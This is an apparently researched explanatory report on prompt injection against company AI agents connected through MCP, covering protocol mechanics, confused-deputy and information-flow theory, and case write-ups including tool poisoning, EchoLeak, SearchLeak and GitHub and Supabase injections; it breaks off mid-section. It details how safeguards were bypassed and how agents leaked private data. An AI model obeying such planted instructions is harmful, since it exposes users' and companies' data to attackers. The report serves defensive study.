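# Prompt injection and the hijacking of authorised AI agents to steal company data through MCP and similar protocols

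## What is a company AI agent connected to, and why can text it reads give it orders?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as instructions. One of the first public examples, in 2022, only made a model print a taunt. Companies have since connected models to their email, files, databases and outside services, so a model that follows the wrong instructions can use the access the company granted it to fetch company data and send it to a stranger.

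The software at risk is the AI agent, a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act for a user. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company agent what the weather is like at the site of a two o'clock meeting. The model only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot look anything up by itself. Its input, called the context, contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools have already returned. Here the context lists a calendar tool and a weather tool. The model first writes a request for the calendar tool in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs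 the lookup, adds the result to the context, say a meeting entry with an address in Leeds, and runs the model again. The model then writes a request for the weather in Leeds, and the software runs it and adds the reply. On the third run, the context contains both results, and the model writes an answer for the employee.

Ordinary software, not the model, accesses the calendar, acting on what the model wrote. It then puts each result in the same context as the employee's question. Almost anyone can send a calendar invitation, so someone outside the company may have written that meeting entry, and the model processes it in the same pass as the employee's own words.

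### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP gives this exchange a common format, so a developer who has connected a database to one AI application does not have to start again for the next. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three components. The host is the AI application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it can run on the same laptop as the host. The host runs a separate client for each server, and each client handles messages to and from its server alone.

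To learn what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, the arguments it accepts, and a tool description: natural-language text that tells the model what the tool does and when to call it. The host pools the tools of all its connected servers into one list for the model. When the model picks one, the client sends a `tools/call` request to the right server. For the weather in Leeds, leaving out some standard metadata, it looks like this:

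```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "Leeds" }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the message format as JSON-RPC, a general-purpose convention that programs use to ask each other to run functions. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The server's reply contains a line of text, perhaps "11°C, light rain", which the host copies into the context.

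The weather tool is the standard example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without the user naming them. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the main specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Whether the employee in the example sees a confirmation box therefore depends on the host's developer and on how the company has set up the host.

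The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports defines two standard ways to carry messages, whose meaning stays the same however they travel. In the local case, the host starts the server as a separate process on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output, the basic text streams that an operating system gives every program. Each message is one line. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on this transport, the same line-by-line format also works over local sockets and network connections. In the remote case, the server runs elsewhere and the client sends each message as an HTTP request, much as a browser submits a form. A remote server usually has many clients, while a local one usually has only one.

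One host can use local and remote servers at once. For example, Claude Desktop can launch a server that reads files on the user's disk while also connecting to one that Sentry, an error-tracking company, runs on its own platform. The way hosts communicate with the two kinds may become more similar. In the Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap*, from August 2026, the maintainers plan to settle on a single transport, with local servers using the HTTP message format over standard input and output.

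### Whose permissions the agent uses

A local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server usually runs with the employee's privileges. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client makers to warn users that a local server has the same privileges as the client. The client is part of an application that the employee started, so the server can open whatever the employee can open unless someone has confined it to a sandbox (a restricted environment).

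A remote server typically relies on a token, a string that the client attaches to its requests as proof of permission. The client receives the token after the employee signs in through a browser and approves the access. Servers must refuse tokens meant for another service. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), found that many implementations leave out authentication altogether. Permission can also be very broad. The NSA warns that users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, give its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which can include reading and writing in both private and public repositories.

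In a large company, the employee may never see an approval screen. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, after which staff inherit access through their existing groups in the company's identity system. Some agents run with no employee at the keyboard. According to the maintainers' Model Context Protocol roadmap, authorisation today assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that run as cloud programs under their own identity or act for a user who is absent. A standard way for servers to recognise such agents is planned but not yet built.

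In all these arrangements, the system receiving the agent's request checks whether the credentials permit the action, but it doesn't receive the context that led to the request. A file store therefore handles a read request with a valid token the same way whether the request came from the employee's question or from a sentence in somebody's calendar invitation.

### The revision of July 2026, and how widely companies use MCP

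There are two different accounts of how an MCP connection works because the revision of 28 July 2026 changed it. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client calling a remote server began with a handshake to exchange version numbers and capabilities. The server then issued a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. This tied the client to one copy of the server or required the operator to share a store of sessions among all the copies, which was awkward for a busy service.

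The new version drops the handshake and the session. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A client can still find out in advance what a server supports by sending a separate request, which every server must implement.

Some jobs still need memory from one call to the next. The Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate gives the example of a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, `basket_id`, which enters the context as part of the tool's result. The model then copies the identifier into the arguments of the next call, which adds an item. The maintainers call such an identifier a handle. They now prefer handles to hidden session data because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another. A handle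 is only supposed to identify the basket, so the server still has to check that the caller is entitled to use the basket. If the server skips the check, anyone who gets hold of the handle can use it.

The revision changes little for prompt injection because it concerns how messages travel between programs. A host still puts the tool results it receives into the model's context. The NSA's paper dates from May 2026, and its remarks about sessions refer to the older design.

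MCP is widely used, but its exact reach is hard to measure. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the main official software kits for building clients and servers were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month by late July 2026, and the TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. On the same day, Anthropic reported over 400 million monthly downloads, a fourfold rise within the year. Download counts are poor estimates of how many people or companies use MCP, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. More concretely, the connector directory for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, lists more than 950 servers, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day. The NSA calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services and lists finance, law and software development among the industries that have deployed it.

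### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection was known before MCP existed. On 3 May 2022 the company Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI as a flaw in GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Preamble made the report public that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), by which time the problem already had a name. Simon Willison (2022) popularised the term "prompt injection" on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2025) later credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it four months earlier when asking whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection.

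Willison's post included an example from Riley Goodside in which GPT-3 received a prompt to translate a text from English into French. The text was an instruction to ignore that request and write a taunt instead, and GPT-3 followed it. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker personally enters the text into the application. It can embarrass a developer or expose the developer's hidden instructions, but the attacker has to be a user of the system.

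Indirect prompt injection removes that requirement. The attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a document for a model to read on someone else's behalf. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it in three settings. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search, fetch web pages, read and send email and consult an address book. Every tool used prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the code of a web page open in the browser beside the chat. For GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, they placed instructions in a comment inside a software package.

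Planted instructions steered the mock assistant and Bing Chat. They could also sway Copilot's suggestions, though much less effectively inside larger applications. In one session, hidden text instructed Bing Chat to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. The assistant made small talk about the user's plans and job, learned that the user was a journalist, and eventually offered a link with the name encoded in it. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat would end a conversation if the user typed certain prohibited prompts, yet followed prompts of that kind when they came from a page. The paper demonstrates attacks on the models of early 2023 and does not measure how often they succeed, but it does establish that someone other than the user can give the model instructions.

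### Why a database can keep commands and data apart and a model cannot

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that looks up customers by surname might build its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL, the language of database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they give the database a command with a blank in it and supply the surname separately. The database fixes the structure of the command independently of the surname, so it treats whatever fills the blank as a value, regardless of the wording. Four days after the post that spread the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea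 how to reliably beat prompt injection".

A language model has no separate slot for data. Software splits the whole context into tokens, which are short chunks of text, and lines them up in a single sequence. From that sequence the model computes which token is likely to come next, then which follows that. The developer's instructions and the calendar entry both go through this calculation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

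MCP returns the weather report in its own labelled field, but that label only governs what passes between programs. Once the host has copied the text into the context, the only remaining separation is, at most, a set of marker tokens showing where the tool result starts and stops. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions between such markers, which makes attacks less likely to work. But this is a learned tendency, and wording that nobody tried in training may get past it, whereas a parameterised query keeps data separate from commands whatever the wording.

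Agents also pose a difficulty that databases never had, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads, whereas a surname in a database is never meant to run as a command. An employee who asks an agent to work through the requests in a shared inbox is asking it to follow instructions in emails, some of them from strangers. Deciding which of those requests the employee had in mind takes judgement and cannot be done from the grammar of the sentences alone.

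David C concludes that prompt injection may well never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be. This conclusion is based on how current models work, and a different design could in principle avoid the problem. In the meantime, David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. This is usually a bug that a programmer can fix. For language models, David C recommends that designers assume the trick will sometimes work and consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

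## How can data be stolen when every step is permitted?

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, and Tymshare had given it permission to write these statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records. As Norm Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

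Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the customer's permissions and Tymshare's permission to write to the system directory, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Screening file names would not have solved this, because someone with legitimate access might want output in that directory, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever staff added one. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would supply a capability for the output file with the request, so a customer without access to the billing records could not make the compiler overwrite them.

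An AI agent also has authority from one party but takes in requests from others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, in which untrusted content exploits the human user's authority. Hardy's solution is hard to apply to agents because it relies on the requester supplying the capability, as Tymshare's customer would have had to do. A planted instruction only has to mention the payroll file, and the model can choose the matching tool from those the user has already granted.

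Researchers use the term in different ways. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve it for cases where the agent has access that its user lacks, as when an employee asks an agent with administrator rights for everyone's salaries and it retrieves them from the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent steered by injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker. The wider sense fits data theft better, because the user is often entitled to the data and only the attacker lacks access.

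### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

A planted instruction leads to theft only if the agent can reach valuable data and send it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, which the agent follows by sending the private data to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and company files but cannot send anything out may obey the attacker and still leak nothing. If the agent never reads untrusted content, it may send data to the wrong place by mistake, but an outsider cannot direct it to do so.

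Willison listed 17 cases reported by researchers between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, but the model was still just as likely to follow planted instructions. MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and a company that does so cannot count on such fixes because no vendor controls the combination.

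*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how these capabilities are distributed among MCP tools. The researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 publicly listed servers, had a language model classify each tool from its description, and then ran the suspicious ones to see what they could do. Human reviewers checked the results at both stages. The researchers confirmed that 1,062 tools had at least one of the three capabilities: 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send text out. Only two tools had all three, and 1,043 had just one. Someone who reviewed the tools one at a time would therefore find almost none that could carry out a theft alone, but a host that pools tools can bring all three capabilities together.

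The figure of 190 probably understates the number of outbound routes. Zhao and colleagues classed only six tools as able both to fetch outside text and to send text out. But a tool that fetches any web address the model supplies can also send data out, because the model can write the data into the address.

In one worked example, a user asks an agent for recent social-media posts about a security conference. One post contains planted instructions, which the agent follows. It opens a configuration file on the user's computer that holds access keys for other services, and emails the contents to the attacker. The theft needs only three legitimate tools, which get posts, read files and send email.

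An agent's capabilities can also connect systems that a company has kept apart. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager whose agent connects to two project trackers, email, the customer support system and a data warehouse. An outsider can file a support ticket but cannot reach the warehouse. The agent can reach both the support system and the warehouse, so separating their networks gives little protection.

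### The question that access control leaves out

The trifecta is a useful warning sign, but it treats all private data alike and all outbound routes alike. A more precise test considers a particular item of data, *d*, and a particular destination, *s*. Access control, the ordinary system of permissions, asks two separate questions:

1. May the agent read *d*?
2. May the agent write to *s*?

Keeping the data confidential depends on a third:

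3. Is everyone who can read *s* entitled to *d*?

In symbols, readers(*s*) ⊆ entitled(*d*), meaning that the people who can read the destination must all be among the people entitled to the data.

Suppose an agent can read 12 sources, including the payroll, customer contracts and the product manual, and can write to 5 outbound routes, including email and a public code repository. An administrator has made 17 grants, one for each source and route. Since the agent can copy from any source to any route, those grants create 12 × 5 = 60 possible flows. They let the agent copy both the product manual and the payroll to the public repository, although the payroll must not go there. Adding a sixth route takes one more grant and creates 12 more flows, but an ordinary permission review would show the administrator only the grant.

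The third condition is much older than AI agents. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) proposed that the owner of each piece of data should specify who may read it. A program may then write the data to an output channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. Myers and Liskov found that this rule removed the need to check permissions when a program reads data. The program can safely process data that its user has no right to see, because it cannot write the result anywhere the user could read it. They still suggested read checks for data such as passwords, which might leak through less obvious channels.

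Access control cannot prevent this kind of theft. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation, so it does not control what a program does with a file after opening it. Firewalls, which filter network traffic, have a similar limitation. A practical firewall must let some messages through, and it does not determine whether they breach confidentiality.

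Agents often merge data from several sources into one summary. Under Myers and Liskov's rule, only people every owner has approved may read the result. If a contract is open to the legal and finance departments, and a forecast to finance and the board, a summary of both may go only to finance. A destination that is acceptable for each source separately is also acceptable for the combination, so the 60 checks in the example cover merged data without adding more.

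*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes the case of an agent that derives private facts by combining sources that are individually harmless. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, count limiting such aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

Siu and colleagues apply the third condition to AI agents under the name "data isolation". Before each tool call, a checker would identify every source that contributed to the call's arguments and confirm that data from each one is allowed to go to the destination. They describe this tracing as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. A model can paraphrase a figure from one document and blend it with content from another, and the resulting sentence has no label showing where its parts came from. Some systems enforce the condition by tracking data outside the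 model.

### Thirty unpaid invoices

In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team published a scenario in which every step passes the ordinary permission checks. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for creating custom agents, to help analysts handle suppliers' invoices. The agent uses an MCP server for Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, to access the list of approved suppliers, and an Outlook connector to correspond with suppliers. It also uses an outside company's MCP server, which checks bank details against a reference database. The service's owner approves the outside server for production use, but nobody does a separate security review.

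The attack has four phases:

1. A developer changes the description of the outside server's tool, an example of tool poisoning. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. The new description tells the agent to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its request as an extra argument, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The agent receives the new description automatically. If the company's settings do not require fresh approval for such a change, its earlier approval of the tool now covers text that nobody there has reviewed.
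3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The model processes the description together with the question, and the agent collects the invoices and includes the summary in its call to the outside server.
4. The outside server returns a plausible "validated" response and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer, and under default settings there may be no alert.

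The agent is allowed to read the invoices because its database query inherits the analyst's permissions, and it is allowed to send data to the outside server because the company put the server on its list of approved destinations. But not everyone who can read what arrives at that server is entitled to the thirty invoices. The server's operator needs one supplier's bank details in order to check them, and has no need to know what the company owes to anyone else. This would be true even if the operator were honest, so a system that checked whether recipients were entitled to the data could have stopped the transfer without recognising an attack.

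The result depends on how finely the company defines *d*. If the company had labelled everything in the database as "supplier data" and cleared that label for the outside server, the invoices would have passed too.

All three parts of the trifecta are present. The outside server supplied the untrusted content through its tool description and was also the outbound route. An administrator who looked for untrusted content only in email and web tools would have missed it.

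Microsoft presents the scenario as an attack pattern, which explains how such a theft can happen but does not document a particular one. It traces the techniques to the security company Invariant Labs, which disclosed them in April 2025, and reports that they were observed in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. It does not give the number of cases and withholds details of any affected organisation.

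### Ways out

Email is the most obvious way to send data out, but blocking it leaves many others. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can pass on stolen data, even if the request only loads an image. Attackers can also use approved services. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported that researchers had found a flaw in Microsoft's assistant that exposed company files and authentication codes through Microsoft's own search engine.

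Data can also move within the company before it leaves. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling agents that hand tasks to one another, treats writing to memory and creating a sub-agent as ways of moving data, like uploads and emails. Memory here means stored text that the software can put back into an agent's context in a later session, when the user or the available tools may be different.

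| Outbound route | Where the data travels | Who may read it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or message | Body or attachment | The recipients | Zhao and colleagues |
| Web request or image load | Web address or body of the request | The site's operator | Willison |
| Link shown to the user | Web address, sent when the user clicks | The site's operator | Willison |
| Public code repository | Text of a proposed change | Anyone who visits | Willison |
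| Upload to cloud storage | The uploaded file | The account holder and anyone with shared access | Errico and colleagues |
| Tool argument | A field in the call | The tool's operator | Microsoft |
| Approved online service | Data that passes through the service | Depends on what the service does with it | Okemwa |
| Memory or a new sub-agent | Stored or handed-over text | Later users and other agents | *DelegateGuard* |

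Tool arguments are easy to overlook because every useful tool needs them. A weather request discloses a location, and a translation request discloses the whole text. Data loss prevention software may not catch a request that discloses too much. According to Shen and colleagues, agents often evade a company's network monitoring systems because those systems do not inspect the contents of MCP messages.

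### Does the attack cross a boundary?

Bleeker (2026), in *How Model Context Protocol (MCP) Exploits Actually Work*, argues that such an attack "happens inside the boundaries of normal operations". Bleeker runs a company that sells controls for AI use and so has an interest in claiming that older security products miss these attacks. Bleeker's description is accurate for the permission checks in Microsoft's scenario, since the company's systems would have approved each request. It is less accurate for the whole attack, because somebody tampered with a tool description and the outside server forwarded the company's data to an attacker, which the company had not permitted. The agent also went beyond what the analyst had asked for. Microsoft places the weakness in the trust boundary between the systems, where no permission check applied.

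Some researchers blame permissions that are too broad. Zhao and colleagues identify two root causes. One is that nothing isolates the choice of the next tool from untrusted text in the context. The other is the lack of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Errico and colleagues also note that MCP tools often have more authority than they need. In the invoice scenario, the analyst had asked about one supplier, so the agent did not need thirty unpaid invoices to answer.

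*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found the same coarseness in three widely used software kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call is permitted with the specific values the model has filled in. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic submitted a prepared call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. A separate checking program with a list of verified accounts refused the same call.

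Such a check works well for account numbers, because an operator can list the acceptable ones in advance, but it is harder to apply to free text. Mellafe Zuvic's program compares an argument with a list only where the operator has written one, so a summary of invoices in a field with no list would pass if the tool and its other arguments were acceptable.

Others argue that even narrow permissions can combine harmfully, and simple arithmetic supports this. A support agent for 1,000 customers must be able to open each customer's account and write to each customer, so the administrator grants it access to 1,000 accounts and 1,000 addresses. The agent can then send any account's details to any address. That makes 1,000,000 possible combinations, of which only 1,000 send customers their own details. Removing any grant would leave a customer without service. The problem is that separate lists of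 accounts the agent can read and addresses it can write to don't specify which account goes with which address.

A company can get around this by granting permissions for one task at a time. While the agent handles a customer's ticket, it can open only that customer's account and reply only to that customer. The only data flow left is a legitimate one. But a system outside the model has to set the limits for each ticket, so it needs to know who is entitled to which data. Least privilege applied this finely can therefore prevent the theft, but the company is then enforcing the third condition as well as the first two.

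Even within a single task, a permitted call can include too much data. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and asked them to prepare a product offer as a tool call. The prompt also contained a memo, of a kind an attacker might plant, claiming that the offer required those details. The details were already in the model's context, so it could include them in the call without fetching anything or using an unexpected tool.

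The researchers tested two DeepSeek and three Claude versions in 24 sessions each, recording the proposed calls without sending them. The models included protected details in 20.8% to 75.0% of their sessions, depending on the version. The prompt explicitly restricted use of these details in 90 of the 120 sessions, but the models still disclosed some in 40 of those 90. Under the strictest wording, the DeepSeek versions disclosed none in their 12 sessions, while the Claude versions disclosed some in 8 of 18. The samples are too small to give reliable rates for individual models, but the results show that a model can misuse data it is already allowed to read, and that a written rule in the prompt does not reliably prevent this.

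The problem also extends across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, for instance because one can write to a place that another reads. For example, one agent might read emails from outside and save notes in a shared folder, while a second reads that folder and the finance database and can send messages to suppliers. The first agent has no access to financial data and the second doesn't read outside text directly, but an instruction in a stranger's email can reach the second through the notes. An administrator who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would not see that path.

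## How do planted instructions arrive in emails, tickets and documents?

In the invoice scenario, an attacker had tampered with a tool. Many attacks don't require this, because the company's own tools deliver the attacker's text while working as intended. For example, an email connector might fetch an email the attacker sent, or a support system might return a ticket the attacker wrote.

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on widely used products since 2023. The attacks differ partly in how much the victim has to do. A one-click attack requires the victim to open a link that the attacker sent, while a zero-click attack requires nothing beyond the victim's ordinary work.

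### An email that waits for a question

The best-known zero-click case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. The security research team Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later pieced the attack together from public accounts in *EchoLeak*, but did not reproduce it.

The attacker sends an employee a text-only email. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot then searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and copies them into its context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, but needs Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs therefore included passages on several subjects that staff often ask about, such as leave of absence, and attached the planted instructions to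 each, according to Willison's (2025) *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

Suppose the employee asks how long new parents can take off. Copilot might retrieve the leave policy, a confidential staffing plan and the attacker's email. The planted instructions direct the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker can't choose a particular file this way, because the model can leak only what the question or the earlier conversation has brought into the context.

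Four safeguards stood between the email and a leak, and Aim Labs got past all of them:

1. **A classifier for incoming text.** Microsoft used a separate program to detect prompt injection before it reached the model. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
2. **A filter for links.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format answers, has two ways of writing a link, and the filter covered only the more common one. A link in the other form survived, although the employee would still have had to click it.
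3. **A filter for images.** This had the same gap. An image needs no click, because the chat window requests it automatically in order to display it.
4. **A list of approved image sources.** The browser would load images only from sites on Microsoft's list. The list included a Microsoft Teams address, and a service there would fetch content from any other address it received.

When the answer appeared, the browser requested the image through the Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server. The requested address contained the stolen text, so the attacker only had to read the server's log. The employee would have seen a broken image at most. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer did not show that a stranger's message had influenced it.

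The model only wrote an answer, and the software that displayed the answer sent the data out, so the attack worked even though Copilot could not send emails on its own. A review limited to the tools the model could call would have missed this route.

In the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5 (high). Both rate the attack as easy to carry out, requiring no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company assumes that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and include some tampering with data.

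Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in an assessment three days after publication. Customers would have struggled to notice a theft, but Microsoft was better placed to look for one because the requests went through its own Teams service.

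Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". That is true only in that the product was real, since the researchers caused the only known leaks themselves. Willison thought EchoLeak less novel and regarded it as an extended version of attacks that hid data in a link, which he had already seen in a dozen products.

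### A link that asks the question itself

In June 2026, the data-security company Varonis disclosed a one-click attack on the same assistant, Copilot. The attack, described in *SearchLeak* (2026), used Copilot's enterprise search page, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The page accepts a query in its web address, so a link can open it with a search already filled in. Copilot treated the text in the address as instructions and carried them out immediately.

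An attacker could therefore put complete instructions into a link to a genuine Microsoft site and send it by email or chat. Security software that screens links had no reason to block the address. Once the victim clicked, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote the title of an email into the address of an image.

Microsoft also had a safeguard for this, which converted any active web code in Copilot's answer into plain text once the answer was finished. But the browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it requested the image before the code was converted. The list of approved image sources included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the email title to the attacker's server.

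Even an email title could help an attacker break into other accounts, because titles often include one-time security codes. Varonis found that the same method could reach message contents, calendar entries and any indexed company files the victim was allowed to open. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, its highest severity level, and fixed it as CVE-2026-42824. Varonis demonstrated the attack but reported no actual victims.

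SearchLeak needed a click, but it gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak did, because the link could specify what to look for. An EchoLeak email could take only what happened to be in the context. SearchLeak also put the attacker's text where the user's own request belongs. Training a model to distrust instructions in retrieved documents would not have covered these instructions, because they did not come from a document.

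Both attacks ended in almost the same way, with the browser requesting an image from an approved Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker. Varonis had already used the first step in an attack it called Reprompt, which inserted instructions into the consumer version of Copilot through a link. It was surprised that the method still worked in the enterprise product.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, another set of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot. CoSnitch combined malicious links with instructions planted in the assistant's stored memory. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its servers. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more zero-click methods, together called ReLeak.

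### Public issues and support tickets

Microsoft controls all of Copilot, so it can change the model's input, the display and the list of approved sites. No single company has that control over an agent that combines MCP servers from different makers.

An early example involved GitHub's official MCP server. In May 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a demonstration on a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers planted instructions in an issue and then, acting as the account's owner, asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent ran in Claude Desktop on Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

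The agent read the issue and followed the planted instructions. It used the owner's access to read the private repositories, then put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Every tool was genuine, and the attacker had only the access that GitHub gives any member of the public.

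By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have stopped the leak. The researchers told DevClass they suspected many users choose "always allow" instead (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). That would be understandable, since a coding agent may make dozens of harmless calls in an hour, and reading a file from a private repository is usually harmless.

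Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, since the server's code contained no error. It recommended a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. An agent that starts with the public repository could not open a private one in the same session. The rule makes the agent less useful, because some legitimate jobs involve several repositories. It also covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that can also send email would need another rule. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product.

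In August 2025, GitHub added a narrower protection to the version of the server it hosts. The server now checks what agents send to public repositories and by default blocks calls containing secrets, meaning credentials such as access tokens. GitHub (2025) acknowledges that this "won't stop non-secret data leaks". It would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary and a plan to emigrate do not look like credentials.

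In a similar demonstration in 2025, the security company General Analysis set up a customer-support application on Supabase, a database hosting service, and connected it to the coding agent in the code editor Cursor through Supabase's MCP server. Posing as a customer, the researchers submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When a developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets, it read a private table of access tokens and added the contents to the ticket as a reply. The researchers could then read the tokens by reopening the ticket.

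Supabase lets a company restrict which rows of a table each user can see, and those restrictions would have kept the customer from reading the tokens. But the agent connected through an administrative role that bypasses them. Supabase responded by recommending read-only access and by surrounding query results with text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. Read-only access would have prevented this leak, because the agent could not have written a reply. The surrounding text gives weaker protection, since the model may still follow the planted instructions. If the same host also has an email tool, an agent with read-only access to the database could still send the data out by email.

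### An error report that ends in a command

An agent that can run programs can do more damage. Sentry collects reports of software errors, including errors from websites running in visitors' browsers. Each site includes a key in its public code so that those browsers can submit reports. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them, so publishing it seemed harmless.

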